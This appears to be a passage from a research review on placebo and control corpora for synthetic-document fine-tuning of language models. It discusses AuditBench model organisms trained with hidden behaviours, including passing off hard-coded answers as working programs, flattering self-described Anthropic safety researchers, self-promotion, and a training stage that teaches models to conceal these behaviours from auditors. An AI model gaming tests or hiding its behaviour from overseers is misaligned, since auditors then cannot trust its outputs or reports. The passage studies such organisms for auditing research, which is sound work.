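The training documents came from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours used to test methods of finding them. Nutter and colleagues used the documents for four of these behaviours: putting animal welfare first, giving only positive feedback to people who say they do safety research at Anthropic, passing off hard-coded answers as working programs, and subtle self-promotion. For each behaviour they trained one copy of Qwen3-14B and one of Llama 3.3 70B. The figures after SDF are averages over the four behaviours.

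| Measure, out of 100 | Qwen3-14B, untouched | Qwen3-14B, after SDF | Llama 3.3 70B, untouched | Llama 3.3 70B, after SDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the target entities are real | 25.1 | 95.1 | 38.5 | 94.8 |
| Separation of real from made-up | 87.4 | 31.4 | 78.0 | 22.6 |
| Separation of real from fictional | 84.8 | 38.6 | 86.5 | 50.3 |

On made-up names, reality drift was therefore 56.0 points for Qwen and 55.4 for Llama. Qwen's belief that famous fictional entities are real also rose, from 3 to 53 per cent for the Tyrell Corporation, the android manufacturer in *Blade Runner*, and from 1 to 55 per cent for Harry Potter. Ordinary ability tests would have given little warning, since the models' average score on knowledge, instruction-following and tool use fell by only about 6 points.

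In a sample of 125 names, Qwen's average belief in made-up entities rose from 6 to 60 per cent, while its belief in real ones stayed at about 91 per cent. If the model had merely become erratic, its belief in real entities such as Marie Curie would have fallen too. A general preference for the word "real" does not fit these results well either. Raising the made-up names from 6 to 60 per cent takes a shift of about 3.2 in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and the same shift would have raised the real names from 91 to above 99 per cent.

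The test favours the untouched model. Nutter and colleagues tried 15 wordings and kept those on which the untouched models separated real from invented names by more than 50 points. They also dropped five names that the untouched Llama got wrong. Any model that responds a little differently to these wordings is likely to score worse than the untouched model. This bias is too small to explain a loss of 56 points, but it could matter in a study that reports a drift of three or four.

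A more serious worry is that the model might rarely give either answer. For most wordings, the untouched model assigned "real" and its alternative a median combined probability of less than 5 per cent. The researchers therefore also let the models write eight continuations of their own for each combination of name, wording and system prompt, and had another model judge whether each continuation asserted that the thing exists.

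| Percentage judged real, 125-name sample | Untouched, from probabilities | After SDF, from probabilities | Untouched, from written replies | After SDF, from written replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, made-up | 5.7 | 60.1 | 1.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, fictional | 6.5 | 52.8 | 0.9 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, made-up | 21.2 | 71.3 | 11.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fictional | 8.4 | 44.8 | 1.7 | 17.6 |

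The written replies also show the drift on made-up names but much less of it on famous fiction, so the figures for Harry Potter and the Tyrell Corporation probably overstate how far these models would drift in conversation. The percentages for written replies exclude any reply the judge marked as unknown. The judge reached a verdict on only 32 per cent of Llama's replies about made-up names after SDF, so the 65 per cent in the table is roughly a fifth of all its replies. Most of the rest committed to neither answer.

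### Preference decisiveness

A model's preferences provide a measure of damage that is independent of its beliefs. Training may legitimately change what a model prefers, but if it still has preferences, it should express them consistently. *Preference decisiveness* measures how far a model's choices between pairs of items differ from a 50/50 split.

Nutter and colleagues use a fixed list of 500 items and have the model make 12,500 choices between two of them, in random order of presentation. They then give each item x a utility μ(x), choosing the values that make the observed choices most likely under this model:

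P(x preferred to y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] ÷ √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half and a large difference into a probability near 0 or 1. Decisiveness is the average of |2P − 1| over all 124,750 possible pairs. It is 0 if every choice is equally likely to go either way and 1 if every choice is certain.

Suppose there are only three items, tea, coffee and cocoa, with utilities 0, 1 and 2. The model then prefers coffee to tea with a probability of 76 per cent, which contributes |2 × 0.76 − 1| = 0.52 to the average. Cocoa against coffee also contributes 0.52, and cocoa against tea contributes 0.84, so the average is 0.63. If training halves the distances, so that the utilities are 0, 0.5 and 1, the average falls to 0.36. The order of preference stays the same, but the model's choices go against it much more often.

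After SDF, decisiveness on a scale of 0 to 100 fell from 65.3 to 33.4 in Qwen3-14B and from 84.8 to 41.6 in Llama 3.3 70B. It fell less in the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters), from 67.7 to 56.8, although that result comes from a single training run for one behaviour.

A low score can come from weak preferences or from choosing by position. A model that always picks the first item would score close to zero, because the random order makes each item win about half of its comparisons. Reporting how often each model picks the first item would help show whether a drop in score came from a new tendency to answer by position.

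### Training text that surfaces uninvited

*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal June 2026 note from the research group Arcadia Alignment, applied the same measure to a wider range of model organisms. Some came from AuditBench, some had learned to play a character, such as a poetic or loving one, and some misbehaved broadly after training on narrowly harmful data. Almost all were less decisive than the models they were made from. Most did well on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, but followed instructions less reliably and predicted ordinary web text less well.

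The researchers also read the models' outputs and found that several AuditBench models mentioned their training documents without being asked about them. When given the prompt "Imagine a world", one model described a world with transparent AI systems, then produced complaints about PRISM-4. When asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, another model cited PRISM-4's communication style.

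To count such cases, Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from the Qwen versions, without any system prompt about PRISM-4. PRISM-4 or Nexus appeared in 15.2 per cent of them. In a sample of 300 of these, 41 per cent were responses to prompts unrelated to AI, technology or the model itself. If the sample is representative, about 6 per cent of all completions contained this kind of leak. About half of these leaks also described the model's hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. The rate in everyday use may well be lower, since some of the prompts were open-ended fragments that the model could continue on any subject.

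Commenters disputed parts of the note. The researchers had found that one Qwen model, which normally reasons between special tags before answering, used them correctly only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent before training. One of AuditBench's creators replied that they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning and in a new chat template, the format that marks who is speaking, that lacked these tags. This probably explained the failure, and AuditBench's main results were for Llama. Another commenter argued that perplexity on web text is a poor measure for models that have been through post-training, and that nobody should expect a model trained to be poetic or flattering to follow precise instructions. On this view, the models are worse assistants because of what they were trained to be, not because they are broken, though their quirks are more obvious than is ideal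 for testing auditors. The same commenter accepted that decisiveness might measure something real.

The changed template explains the broken reasoning but not the loss of decisiveness, which Nutter and colleagues also found in Llama and in models they had trained on documents alone. The leakage figure is less certain because all 18,584 completions came from the Qwen models with the changed template, but independent researchers commented that they had also found leakage in many public model organisms outside AuditBench. Their method generates many completions from the trained model and ranks them by how much more probable they are under that model than under a trusted reference model. Completions that reveal the trained behaviour very often appear near the top, and some repeat training text word for word.

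### Contradictions between repeated answers

Another weakness of forced choices, like those used to measure decisiveness, is that a model with no preference between two items still has to name one. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, cite an experiment on preferences between nations in which GPT-4o chose a neutral option every time one was available. To exclude such cases, they wrote 175 short, clear questions on which a sensible model should have a settled answer, such as whether someone who has had four beers may drive home. The model answers freely, and saying every time that it has no view counts as consistent.

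They put each question to a model 20 times. A judge model then sorts the 20 answers into groups so that answers in different groups contradict each other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the model's incoherence on that question is the entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The exponential of the entropy, e^H, can be read as the number of equally common positions. If all 20 answers agree, H is 0 and e^H is 1. If they split evenly between two positions, H is 0.69 and e^H is 2. If one answer differs from the other 19, H is 0.20 and e^H is 1.2.

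The 16 chat models tested from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06. The fine-tuned models, all made from GPT-4.1, averaged 0.10 to 0.85 higher. The model trained to write insecure code averaged 0.89, or about 2.4 positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the untouched GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time.

One of these models was trained on individually harmless answers that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It often identified itself as Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?". The name seems to surface in many contexts, as PRISM-4 does in the AuditBench models, so the model's answers about itself are weaker evidence that it had adopted Hitler as a persona than earlier work took them to be.

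The judge's groupings held up well when the researchers shuffled the answers, used a smaller judge model or tested the judge on sets with a known correct grouping. The choice of questions is more open to doubt, because post-training gives chat models an advantage by teaching them settled answers to many of the same questions. Loss of ability may also explain part of the result. The models trained on insecure code and on exploiting flaws in scoring were the most incoherent, and they lost 16 and 20 points on a test of school mathematics. Most of the others had no such loss but still contradicted themselves more than GPT-4.1 did.

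None of these models was trained with SDF, so the study shows only that narrow fine-tuning can cause contradictions, not that documents about Nexus Research would. Among the remedies tested on the models trained on slanted economics answers, changing the tone of the answers made no clear difference, but mixing in unrelated, harmless data restored the models' consistency to its original level. The extra data could have protected the models from damage by the procedure, but the slanted answers could just as well have had less influence because they were a smaller part of the training.

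### Two explanations for reality drift

Comparing the trained model with the untouched one can't settle the first section's question of whether reality drift comes from the content of the training documents or from the training procedure. The AuditBench documents always treat Nexus Research and PRISM-4 as real, so the model may have learned to treat other unfamiliar names as real too. Alternatively, thousands of updates on plain documents may have weakened what post-training had taught it about separating fact from fiction.

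Nutter and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with ordinary SDF, using documents for five false facts without the Nexus story. Decisiveness fell from 65.3 to 30.6, slightly more than with the Nexus documents, and average ability fell by 15 points instead of 6. But the separation of real from made-up names fell from 87.3 to 67.4, a drift of 20 points instead of 56. If the procedure alone caused the drift, the training that did more general damage should have caused more of it. This is limited evidence that the content of the Nexus documents was part of the cause, although differences between the two training recipes could also have contributed.

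Slocum and colleagues place a marker at the start of each document. Nutter and colleagues left it out of their main runs and did not mix in web pages, so their figures may overstate the drift from a more careful recipe. When they added the marker to the same Nexus documents, Qwen's average belief in made-up names fell from 58.8 to 27.7 per cent, still far above the untouched model's 6 per cent. The trained behaviour also became weaker. The model may have learned from the marker that invented names are real only in marked documents, which would be a change in how it applies the content. The marker may also have reduced the effect of the training on everything outside such documents.

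Further training on conversations has a similarly ambiguous effect. AuditBench's recipe includes a second stage that teaches the model to hide its behaviour, and one version of this stage uses about 4,000 example conversations. After this version, belief in made-up names, judged by Qwen's written replies, fell from 58 to 4 per cent, and belief in the target entities fell from 98 to 49 per cent. The conversations could have repaired damage to post-training, which would explain the first fall, but the second suggests that the model may simply have lost some of what the documents had taught it. There is stronger evidence that the training procedure contributes to the drift. When Nutter and colleagues trained a model on such documents before its post-training, it showed almost no drift, although it believed in the target entities about as firmly. The content alone therefore does not seem to be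 enough to cause the drift, but this recipe also differed in other ways, since it trained all the weights and mixed in web pages.

Leakage raises a different problem, because the untouched model never mentions PRISM-4 and neither would a model trained on any other documents. Subtracting a placebo-trained model's rate of zero would therefore attribute all of the leakage to the content, even though a model trained the same way on documents about an invented ferry company might mention ferries just as often. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to count how often each model mentions its own training material.

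## Neutral placebo corpora

The simplest placebo corpus is a neutral one, which contains nothing that bears on the target belief. The usefulness of the resulting content-effect estimate depends on how well the placebo and target corpora match and on whether the neutral text itself affects the measured outcome.

### What has to match

To build a placebo for the cake claim, a researcher could reuse the pipeline that produced the cake documents, changing only the starting description from a world with hotter ovens to something true and unremarkable, such as how public libraries lend books. Each library document would match the cake document it replaces in type and approximate token count.

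If the two runs differ in any of the following, the difference can pass for an effect of the content.

| Property to match | What a mismatch could add to the apparent content effect |
|---|---|
| Generator model | Habits and attitudes of the model that wrote one corpus but not the other |
| Genre | Differences in tone, such as how confidently a news article and a textbook assert things |
| Document length | A change in the length of the model's answers, which may sway a judge model |
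| Total tokens | More practice for one model than for the other |
| Chat format | The effect of training on plain documents, or on replies in a certain voice |
| Optimiser steps (updates to the weights) | More opportunity for one model's weights to move |
| Learning rate | Larger moves at each step |
| Adapter size | A wider range of possible changes to one model |

Two corpora can match in number of documents and training steps but differ in number of tokens. Suppose the cake corpus and the library corpus each have 40,000 documents and the researcher trains on 16 at a time, which gives 2,500 steps for each. If the cake documents average 500 tokens and the library documents 300, one model trains on 20 million tokens and the other on 12 million.

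Wu and colleagues matched their neutral corpus unusually closely to their belief corpora. For each everyday situation, they asked GPT-4o for seven replies in a single call, one reflecting each of the six beliefs they studied and one that was emotionally neutral. They therefore trained the neutral and belief adapters on the same 343 combinations of situation and question, with the same system prompt and settings, and only the replies differed. This is possible because each reply is short and answers a prompt that the researchers can hold constant. A letter from the billing department of Nexus Research has no such prompt, so its neutral counterpart will differ from it in many more ways.

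The researcher also has to check the placebo for anything related to the outcome. Documents about libraries name many institutions that may be rare in the model's earlier training data, and training on them could make the model more likely to treat unfamiliar names as real. That might affect its answer to a question about Orrenhaus Labs, though not to one about sponge cakes.

### Equal steps, unequal learning

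Even when every setting is the same, the target corpus may change the weights more than the placebo does, because each token's effect on the weights in next-token training depends on how badly the model predicted it. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, the loss −log p changes at a rate of p − 1 as that token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) rises. The size of this rate is 0.1 for a token to which the model gave 90 per cent probability and 0.99 for one to which it gave 1 per cent. A sentence about baking a sponge at 450°F contains at least one token that the model predicts badly, while sentences about library opening hours contain few.

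Common optimisers such as AdamW, which Wu and colleagues used, partly correct for this by rescaling the pull on each weight according to its recent size. How far the weights move then depends more on whether the pulls point in the same direction. After 2,500 steps of equal length in one direction, the weights end up 2,500 step lengths from where they started, but if the directions are unrelated, the typical distance is the square root of 2,500, or 50 step lengths. Real training falls in between, but a corpus that returns to one claim in every document probably pushes the weights more consistently than a corpus on varied subjects. After the same number of steps, the placebo-trained model could therefore be much closer to the untouched model than the model trained on the claim is. The researcher would then underestimate the procedure effect and attribute the missing part to the content.

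Across 237 successful attempts by Hunter and colleagues to strengthen or weaken a trait, by training or by prompting, the other traits tended to change more when the target trait changed more (rank correlation 0.45). Neutral text has no target trait to change, so a small shift after placebo training may partly reflect how little the model learned. The same number of passes can also affect models differently. One pass through 50 examples was enough for their 9-billion-parameter models but had no measurable effect on the 120-billion-parameter one, which they trained for three passes.

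One remedy is to measure the size of each update and equalise it. For an adapter, the natural measure is the norm, or overall length, of the product of its two matrices, combined over all layers. The researcher can compare the two runs at checkpoints where the norms are equal, or multiply the placebo's update by a factor after training. Nutter and colleagues use such a factor to vary the strength of an update:

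weights in use = untouched weights + α × trained update

At α = 1, the adapter is exactly as training left it. Scaling it above 1 can itself cause damage. In a model trained directly on bad medical advice, coherence as rated by a judge model had dropped below 80 per cent by α = 1.25. A researcher who scaled up a placebo to match a larger update might therefore see damage that ordinary training on neutral text would not cause.

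Updates of similar size can also have different effects. Nutter and colleagues trained two adapters on risky financial advice, the first on a post-trained model and the second on its base model. One of the two matrices had a norm of 1.57 in the first adapter and 1.66 in the second. With the first adapter, 17 per cent of the post-trained model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With the second, added to the same post-trained model at α = 1, none were. The norm of one matrix is only a rough guide to the size of the whole update, but such a large difference in misalignment suggests that the direction of the update mattered more than its size.

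Another option is to train each model until it stops improving. Wu and colleagues trained each adapter for up to eight passes, stopped when predictions on held-out situations had not improved for two passes, and kept the best checkpoint. This avoids stopping one model's training too early because its text is harder to learn, but the neutral and belief adapters may have had different numbers of updates.

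Comparing the models at a single checkpoint can also mislead, because damage does not always build up steadily. In the false-fact runs described in the previous section, Nutter and colleagues measured a reality drift of 27 points at an earlier checkpoint, when belief in the false facts was 84 per cent, and 20 points at the end of training, when belief was 93 per cent. Testing the target-trained and placebo-trained models at several checkpoints would show whether the content effect depends on when training stops.

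Whether to equalise the size of the updates depends on the question. If surprising claims change the weights more because they are surprising, the extra change is a result of the content, and equalising it would remove part of the effect under study. Training on each corpus for the same number of steps shows the overall effect of using one corpus instead of the other, while equalising the update sizes shows whether the target corpus moved the model in a different direction. Reporting the size of both updates lets readers judge which kind of difference they are looking at.

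### Training on nothing in particular

Hunter and colleagues measured how much a model's character changes when the training data displays no particular trait. They studied 24 traits, including power-seeking, sycophancy, caring about the user and claiming to be sentient. Their three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and Nemotron-3-Super, with 120 billion parameters. For each trait, they fine-tuned a copy of each model on 50 answers that displayed it. They then asked every copy at least 100 test questions for each trait. A judge model discarded answers that gave no evidence about the trait and scored the rest from 0 to 100.

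They convert each score s to a scale that stretches the two ends:

L = ln[(s + 0.5) ÷ (100.5 − s)]

A rise from 50 to 60 adds 0.40 to L, while a rise from 89 to 99 adds 2.14. Without this step, a trait that was already near its maximum would seem hardly able to change. The spillover from training on trait A to trait B is then:

S(A→B) = [average L for B after training on A − average L for B in the untouched model] ÷ σ

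The divisor σ is the standard deviation of L for trait B across individual test prompts in the untouched model and all the copies trained in the same way. Suppose training for cooperation raises every score for claiming sentience from 20 to 40, and σ is 2. L rises from −1.37 to −0.40, so the spillover is 0.97 ÷ 2, or about 0.48 standard deviations.

To find the part of this total change that does not depend on trait A, Hunter and colleagues trained three more copies of each model on datasets built like the trait datasets but designed to display "nothing in particular". The average change in these copies can be called the placebo shift. They also made a second estimate, which needs no placebo. *Drift* is the average spillover onto a trait from all the runs that targeted other traits:

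drift(B) = average of S(A→B) over all trained traits A other than B

If training for cooperation, for certainty and for risk-taking all make a model claim sentience more often, the shared part of the change probably isn't specific to any of them. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift and the placebo shift had the same direction for three notable changes but differed in size.

| Trait in Qwen3.5-9B | Drift | Placebo shift |
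|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Across all the traits in this model, the placebo shift was about half as large as a typical spillover. Across the 24 traits and three models together, drift and the placebo shift had a rank correlation of 0.46, so traits that moved more on one measure tended to move more on the other.

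Hunter and colleagues also tested how well each measure predicts the spillover between any two traits after fine-tuning. When they used drift as the predictor, they left the run they were predicting out of the average.

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with the measured spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Drift | 0.58 |
| A system prompt that asks the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
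| The best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Placebo shift | 0.34 |

A prediction from drift ignores which trait the run targeted, but it does as well as prompting the model for that trait. Much of the pattern that a before-and-after comparison would attribute to cooperation training would therefore also appear after narcissism training. The placebo shift predicts less well, though about as well as Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the definitions and test questions for every trait. These are correlations between rankings, so they don't measure how large the shifts are. A placebo shift one-fifth as large as the drift on every trait would still rank the traits in the same order.

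As the first section mentioned, drift moved Qwen3.5-9B towards its base version, as if fine-tuning had undone some of the post-training. Across the 24 traits, Hunter and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between the drift and the gap between the untouched model and its base version. Two other effects could explain part of this correlation. Scores near the end of the scale have more room to move towards the middle, and the drift and the gap are both calculated by subtracting the same untouched score, so an error in that score shifts both in the same direction. Controlling for the untouched score lowers the correlation to a still substantial 0.72.

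The placebo shift also pointed towards the base model, but the correlation was only 0.43. With 24 traits, this is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from near zero to about 0.7, so it is less certain that neutral training alone moves the model towards its base version. The drift's stronger movement towards the base model may come partly from content, since answers that display spite or narcissism are unlike those of a post-trained assistant.

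If fine-tuning undoes post-training, it might also weaken a model's caution about unfamiliar names, which is one of the two explanations for reality drift. The Qwen runs can't settle this, because none of the 24 traits concerns belief in invented entities and the models received only about seven updates, all on conversations, compared with about 2,500 on plain documents in the Nexus Research runs.

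### Why drift and the placebo shift differ

If the procedure had the same effect in every run, the two measures would break down like this:

drift(B) = procedure effect on B + average content effect on B of the other traits

placebo shift(B) = procedure effect on B + effect on B of whatever the neutral text contains

Drift equals the procedure effect only if the content effects of the other traits cancel out, which there is little reason to expect. The trained traits include narcissism, spitefulness, punitiveness and compliance with harmful requests as well as honesty and cooperation. In the main runs, Hunter and colleagues always trained towards the high end of the trait, so any imbalance in the list of traits carries over into the average. They also acknowledge that their answers never display one trait cleanly. For instance, if many of the datasets had the model talk about its own wishes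 and attitudes, that alone could explain why so many runs made it more likely to claim sentience.

The gap could also be wider because learning to answer spitefully probably requires a larger change to the weights than learning to answer in no particular way. The selection of runs tends to widen it too. Hunter and colleagues excluded any run that moved its own trait by less than 0.2, which removed 5 of the 24 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3.5-9B. Drift is therefore averaged only over runs in which the model demonstrably learned something, while the neutral runs have no such filter.

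Noise probably accounts for some of the difference in predictive success. The placebo shift for each model is an average of three runs, while the drift is an average of about twenty. Even if both had the same true value, the average of three runs would be less accurate and so predict less well.

The choice between them can change a study's conclusion. Suppose training Qwen3.5-9B to be more certain produced a spillover of 0.90 on claiming sentience. Subtracting the placebo shift of 0.15 would leave a content effect of 0.75, which would suggest that confidence and claims of sentience are closely linked in the model. Subtracting the drift of 0.72 would leave only 0.18. Both results could be correct, because the first compares training for certainty with training on bland answers, while the second compares it with training for some other trait.

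### The model that wrote the text

Even text that isn't meant to display any trait may pass on traits of the model that wrote it. In an earlier version of their experiments, with 29 traits, Hunter and colleagues had three models write answers without any instructions about how to behave. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each model's answers. For each trait, they then compared the difference between the writer's score and the original Llama's score with the change in Llama's score after training.

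| Model that wrote the answers | Correlation between the writer's difference from Llama and Llama's change |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.71 |
| Nemotron-120B | 0.38 (no better than chance) |

Llama therefore moved towards the writer's character in at least two of the three cases. If Qwen3-8B is more flattering than Llama, for example, training Llama on Qwen3-8B's answers to ordinary questions tends to make it more flattering too. The writer's difference from Llama and Llama's change after training are both calculated by subtracting the untouched Llama's score. Errors in that score would therefore create some correlation by themselves, but they are unlikely to explain one of 0.90. It isn't clear why Nemotron's influence was so much weaker, since only one copy of Llama was trained on each writer's answers.

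A procedure effect can therefore be partly imitation of the model that wrote the placebo. Fine-tuning on a placebo written by GPT-4.1-mini might change different traits than fine-tuning on one written by Qwen3-8B. When the same model writes both the placebo and the target corpus, the influence of its character should largely cancel in the subtraction. It may not cancel completely, because a model instructed to write as a narcissist no longer writes in its usual manner.

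Reading the placebo for signs of the writer's character is not a sufficient check. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on *subliminal learning*, in which traits pass from one model to another through data that never mentions them. To remove the writer's influence, a researcher could have the model write the placebo itself before fine-tuning, so that it has no other character to imitate. However, this placebo would no longer match a target corpus from a different writer, and the model would already predict its own text so well that training on it might barely change the model.

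### Neutral replies in the study of self-beliefs

Despite the close match, training on Wu and colleagues' neutral replies made models choose "I am worthy" replies more often, as described in the first section. The rate rose by 24.4 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 15.6 in Gemma-4-E4B and 13.9 in Qwen3-8B. Llama chose "I am worthy" replies for about a quarter of the situations before training and about half afterwards, although it had not been trained on any of them.

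A calm reply about a late bus may sound more like someone secure in their own worth than like someone who feels worthless. If so, training on emotionally neutral replies can still shift scores on this questionnaire, and part of the apparent procedure effect comes from the placebo's content. Comparing against the untouched model avoids this problem but doesn't control for the effects of training itself, which is a reason to report both comparisons, as Wu and colleagues do.

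Averaging over the six beliefs hides the effect entirely. For each situation, the model chooses exactly one of six replies, so the shares of the six beliefs add up to 100 per cent both before and after training. Whatever a neutral adapter adds to one belief, it must take from the others:

sum over the six beliefs of (share after neutral training − share before) = 0

In Llama, the 24.4 points gained by "worthy" came from the other five beliefs, which lost an average of 4.9 points each. Across all six adapters, the trained belief rose by an average of 22.0 points in Llama, 19.2 in Qwen and 18.9 in Gemma. These averages are the same whether the baseline is the untouched model or the neutral adapter, but this is not evidence that neutral training is harmless, because the neutral adapter's shifts necessarily average zero across the six beliefs.

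For a single belief, the comparison with neutral training matters a great deal. Suppose the share of "incapable" is 20 per cent in the untouched model, 15 per cent after neutral training and 40 per cent after training on that belief. The total change is 20 points but the content effect is 25, so a before-and-after comparison would understate the effect, whereas it overstated the effect for "worthy". Wu and colleagues found that the belief adapter chose the belief it was trained on more often than the neutral adapter did in all 18 combinations of belief and training seed, so the specific effect does not depend on the averaging.

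They also used neutral replies to vary the amount of target content without changing the amount of training text. In Llama, they replaced 20 to 80 per cent of the replies from a negative belief with neutral ones. The more target replies remained, the more the model moved towards that belief specifically, rather than towards the other two negative ones (a rank correlation of 0.51). Since fine-tuning took place in every condition, this makes it harder to attribute the change to fine-tuning in general.

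On other outcomes, the neutral adapters separated the effect of the voice from the effect of the beliefs. Wu and colleagues had trained all the adapters to reply as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. In response to 40 messages from users in distress, the neutral adapter suggested seeking help less often than the untouched model, by 33 percentage points in Llama and 23 in Qwen. The 10-point difference in Gemma could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to training the model to speak as a person. Anyone who tested only the "worthless" adapter might have concluded that a model with low self-worth stops recommending help. Refusals of harmful requests, by contrast, stayed between 94 and 100 per cent for every adapter, including the neutral one.

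### Web pages in place of the Nexus documents

Nutter and colleagues used their placebo in a longer training pipeline. They trained all the weights of the Qwen3-14B base model on a mixture of web pages and synthetic documents about an assistant that puts animal welfare first. The web pages came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text of the kind used in pre-training. For the control, they replaced each synthetic document with the same number of tokens of web text. Training again on this kind of text is called *replay*. They then post-trained the models on 200,000 samples of chat, science and software engineering.

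The difference between these two models estimates the content effect of documents seen before post-training. The models are well matched on the amount of text and on later training, but not on the generator or genre of the documents. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages, while the target documents are machine-written letters, reports and articles. If machine-written prose makes a model more credulous whatever its subject, the estimated content effect will include that increase.

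The control's own scores show why a replay control and the released model are not interchangeable as baselines. The control had never been trained on the names Nexus Research and PRISM-4, yet it gave them an average probability of 53 per cent of being real, compared with 25 per cent for the released Qwen3-14B. The corresponding model trained on the documents gave about 94 per cent. Compared with the released model, the documents would seem to have raised belief by about 69 points, but 28 of those points also appeared in the control without any documents about Nexus Research. The rise over the control was about 41 points.

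Those 28 points can't be attributed to the web text, because the control and the released model also had different post-training. The developers' post-training was far more extensive and may have taught the released model to be more suspicious of unfamiliar names. To separate the two causes, Nutter and colleagues would have needed a third model that received their own post-training without the extra web text first.

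The control is also a much weaker model. It averaged 38 out of 100 on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and tool use, compared with about 81 for the released Qwen3-14B, and its preference decisiveness was 18 instead of 65. When Nutter and colleagues trained the finished control directly on the documents, decisiveness fell by 7 points, from 18 to 11. The same kind of training had lowered the released model's decisiveness by about 32 points. The smaller drop doesn't mean that the training was gentler, because the control had less decisiveness to lose.

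The control for that directly trained model is the untouched model rather than a placebo, so the comparison can't show whether neutral documents would have done the same damage at that stage. The paper's main text reports no model trained on neutral documents after post-training. Its checks on the directly trained models vary adapter size, learning rate, number of passes and random seed, but all use the documents about Nexus Research.

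The missing placebo would take fairly little compute. It would involve training an adapter of the same size on the released Qwen3-14B, with about 2,500 updates on neutral documents of the same lengths, and then running the same test of 151 names. If belief in made-up names such as Orrenhaus Labs rose from 6 per cent to about 60 per cent, training on documents would be enough to explain reality drift. If it stayed near 6 per cent and the overall weight changes in the two runs were of similar size, the cause would be something that the Nexus documents contain and the neutral ones lack. That could be the particular story or just the presence of invented names in confident prose, and comparison with a neutral corpus wouldn't distinguish between these.

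## Corpora with other, opposite or scrambled content

A neutral placebo cannot show which feature of the Nexus Research documents, if any, causes reality drift. A researcher can test this by training another model on a control corpus that shares some of those features. For example, the corpus could be 40,000 letters, reports and articles about an invented ferry company, written as confidently as the originals. If the ferry documents raised belief in Orrenhaus Labs as much as the Nexus Research documents did, the drift would not depend on the story of an AI company and its assistant.

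| Control corpus | Example | What it holds fixed | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite claim | Documents that recommend 250°F for cakes, as a control for 450°F | Subject and most of the vocabulary | Reading a lot about ovens changes the answers, whatever the temperature |
| Different claim, same tone | Reactions of someone who feels worthless, as a control for someone who feels incapable | Negative or positive tone | The model has only become gloomier or more cheerful |
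| Another false claim | Documents about an invented law on library fines | Falsity and confident style | Any confident falsehood makes the model more credulous |
| Unrelated character | A museum keeper, as a control for a cautious investor | Training method and the presence of a distinct character | Taking on any character has the effect |
| Scrambled pairs | Descriptions of coding errors attached to the wrong tasks | Wording, length and format | Practice with the format is enough |
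| Same answers, harmless purpose | Insecure code that a user requests for teaching | The answers the model learns to write | Learning to write such answers is enough |
| Same documents, labelled fictional | The cake documents with a notice that the claim is untrue | Nearly every word | Exposure to the text is enough, even if the text disowns the claim |

The drawback of these controls is that their content has effects too. Let C be the effect of a corpus's content relative to a neutral placebo. Then:

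Y(target) − Y(control) = C(target) − C(control)

Suppose training on the 450°F documents makes a model recommend baking bread 12 degrees hotter than a placebo-trained model would, and training on the 250°F documents makes it recommend 8 degrees cooler. The two models then differ by 20 degrees, which is more than either corpus caused. A control corpus with content of its own is therefore most useful alongside a neutral placebo.

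### Six beliefs about the self

Wu and colleagues trained models on six beliefs, so that each could serve as a control for the other five. The beliefs form three pairs of opposites: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, and incapable and capable. "Incapable" can be compared with "worthless", which is also negative but about a different subject, or with "capable", which makes the opposite claim about the same subject.

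The design draws on Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. In this model, a core belief about the self shapes many levels of a person's thinking, including their rules for living, immediate thoughts, what they notice and how they explain events. Wu and colleagues trained each model only on immediate thoughts, in answer to questions such as "What went through your mind?". For each belief, at most 1.2 per cent of the replies contained words that name a belief.

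They then tested the other levels with the six-way-choice questionnaire described earlier, which has 96 situations, 12 for each of eight levels. The model generates no text, and its choice is the reply to which it assigns the highest average log-probability per token. Nine clinicians without the answer key matched 79.5 per cent of the replies to the intended belief, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance. The main analysis covers the 60 situations at five levels, because Wu and colleagues had decided beforehand to leave out the trained level and two others that overlapped with the training questions.

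They set out three possible outcomes. If a model had learned only the wording of the training replies, its choices at the other levels should change in no particular direction. If it had picked up a negative or positive tone, all three beliefs with that tone should become more common. If it had acquired the belief, that belief in particular should become more common.

In ten models from three families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the trained belief's share of choices at the five untrained levels rose by 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points, averaged over the six beliefs. This average started at 16.7 per cent, because the shares of six replies always average one sixth whatever the model prefers, and ended between 31 and 41 per cent. The rise at untrained levels was 0.70 to 1.38 times the rise at the trained level.

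Tone accounts for part of this. The trained belief made up 46 to 52 per cent of the choices that matched its tone, compared with 33 per cent under an even split among the three beliefs with that tone. In Llama-3.1-8B, 76.9 per cent of choices had the trained tone. If only tone had changed, these would have split evenly, giving the trained belief 76.9 ÷ 3 = 25.6 per cent, a rise of 8.9 points. The actual rise was about 23 points, so tone could explain a little over a third of it. The same calculation gives similar fractions for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

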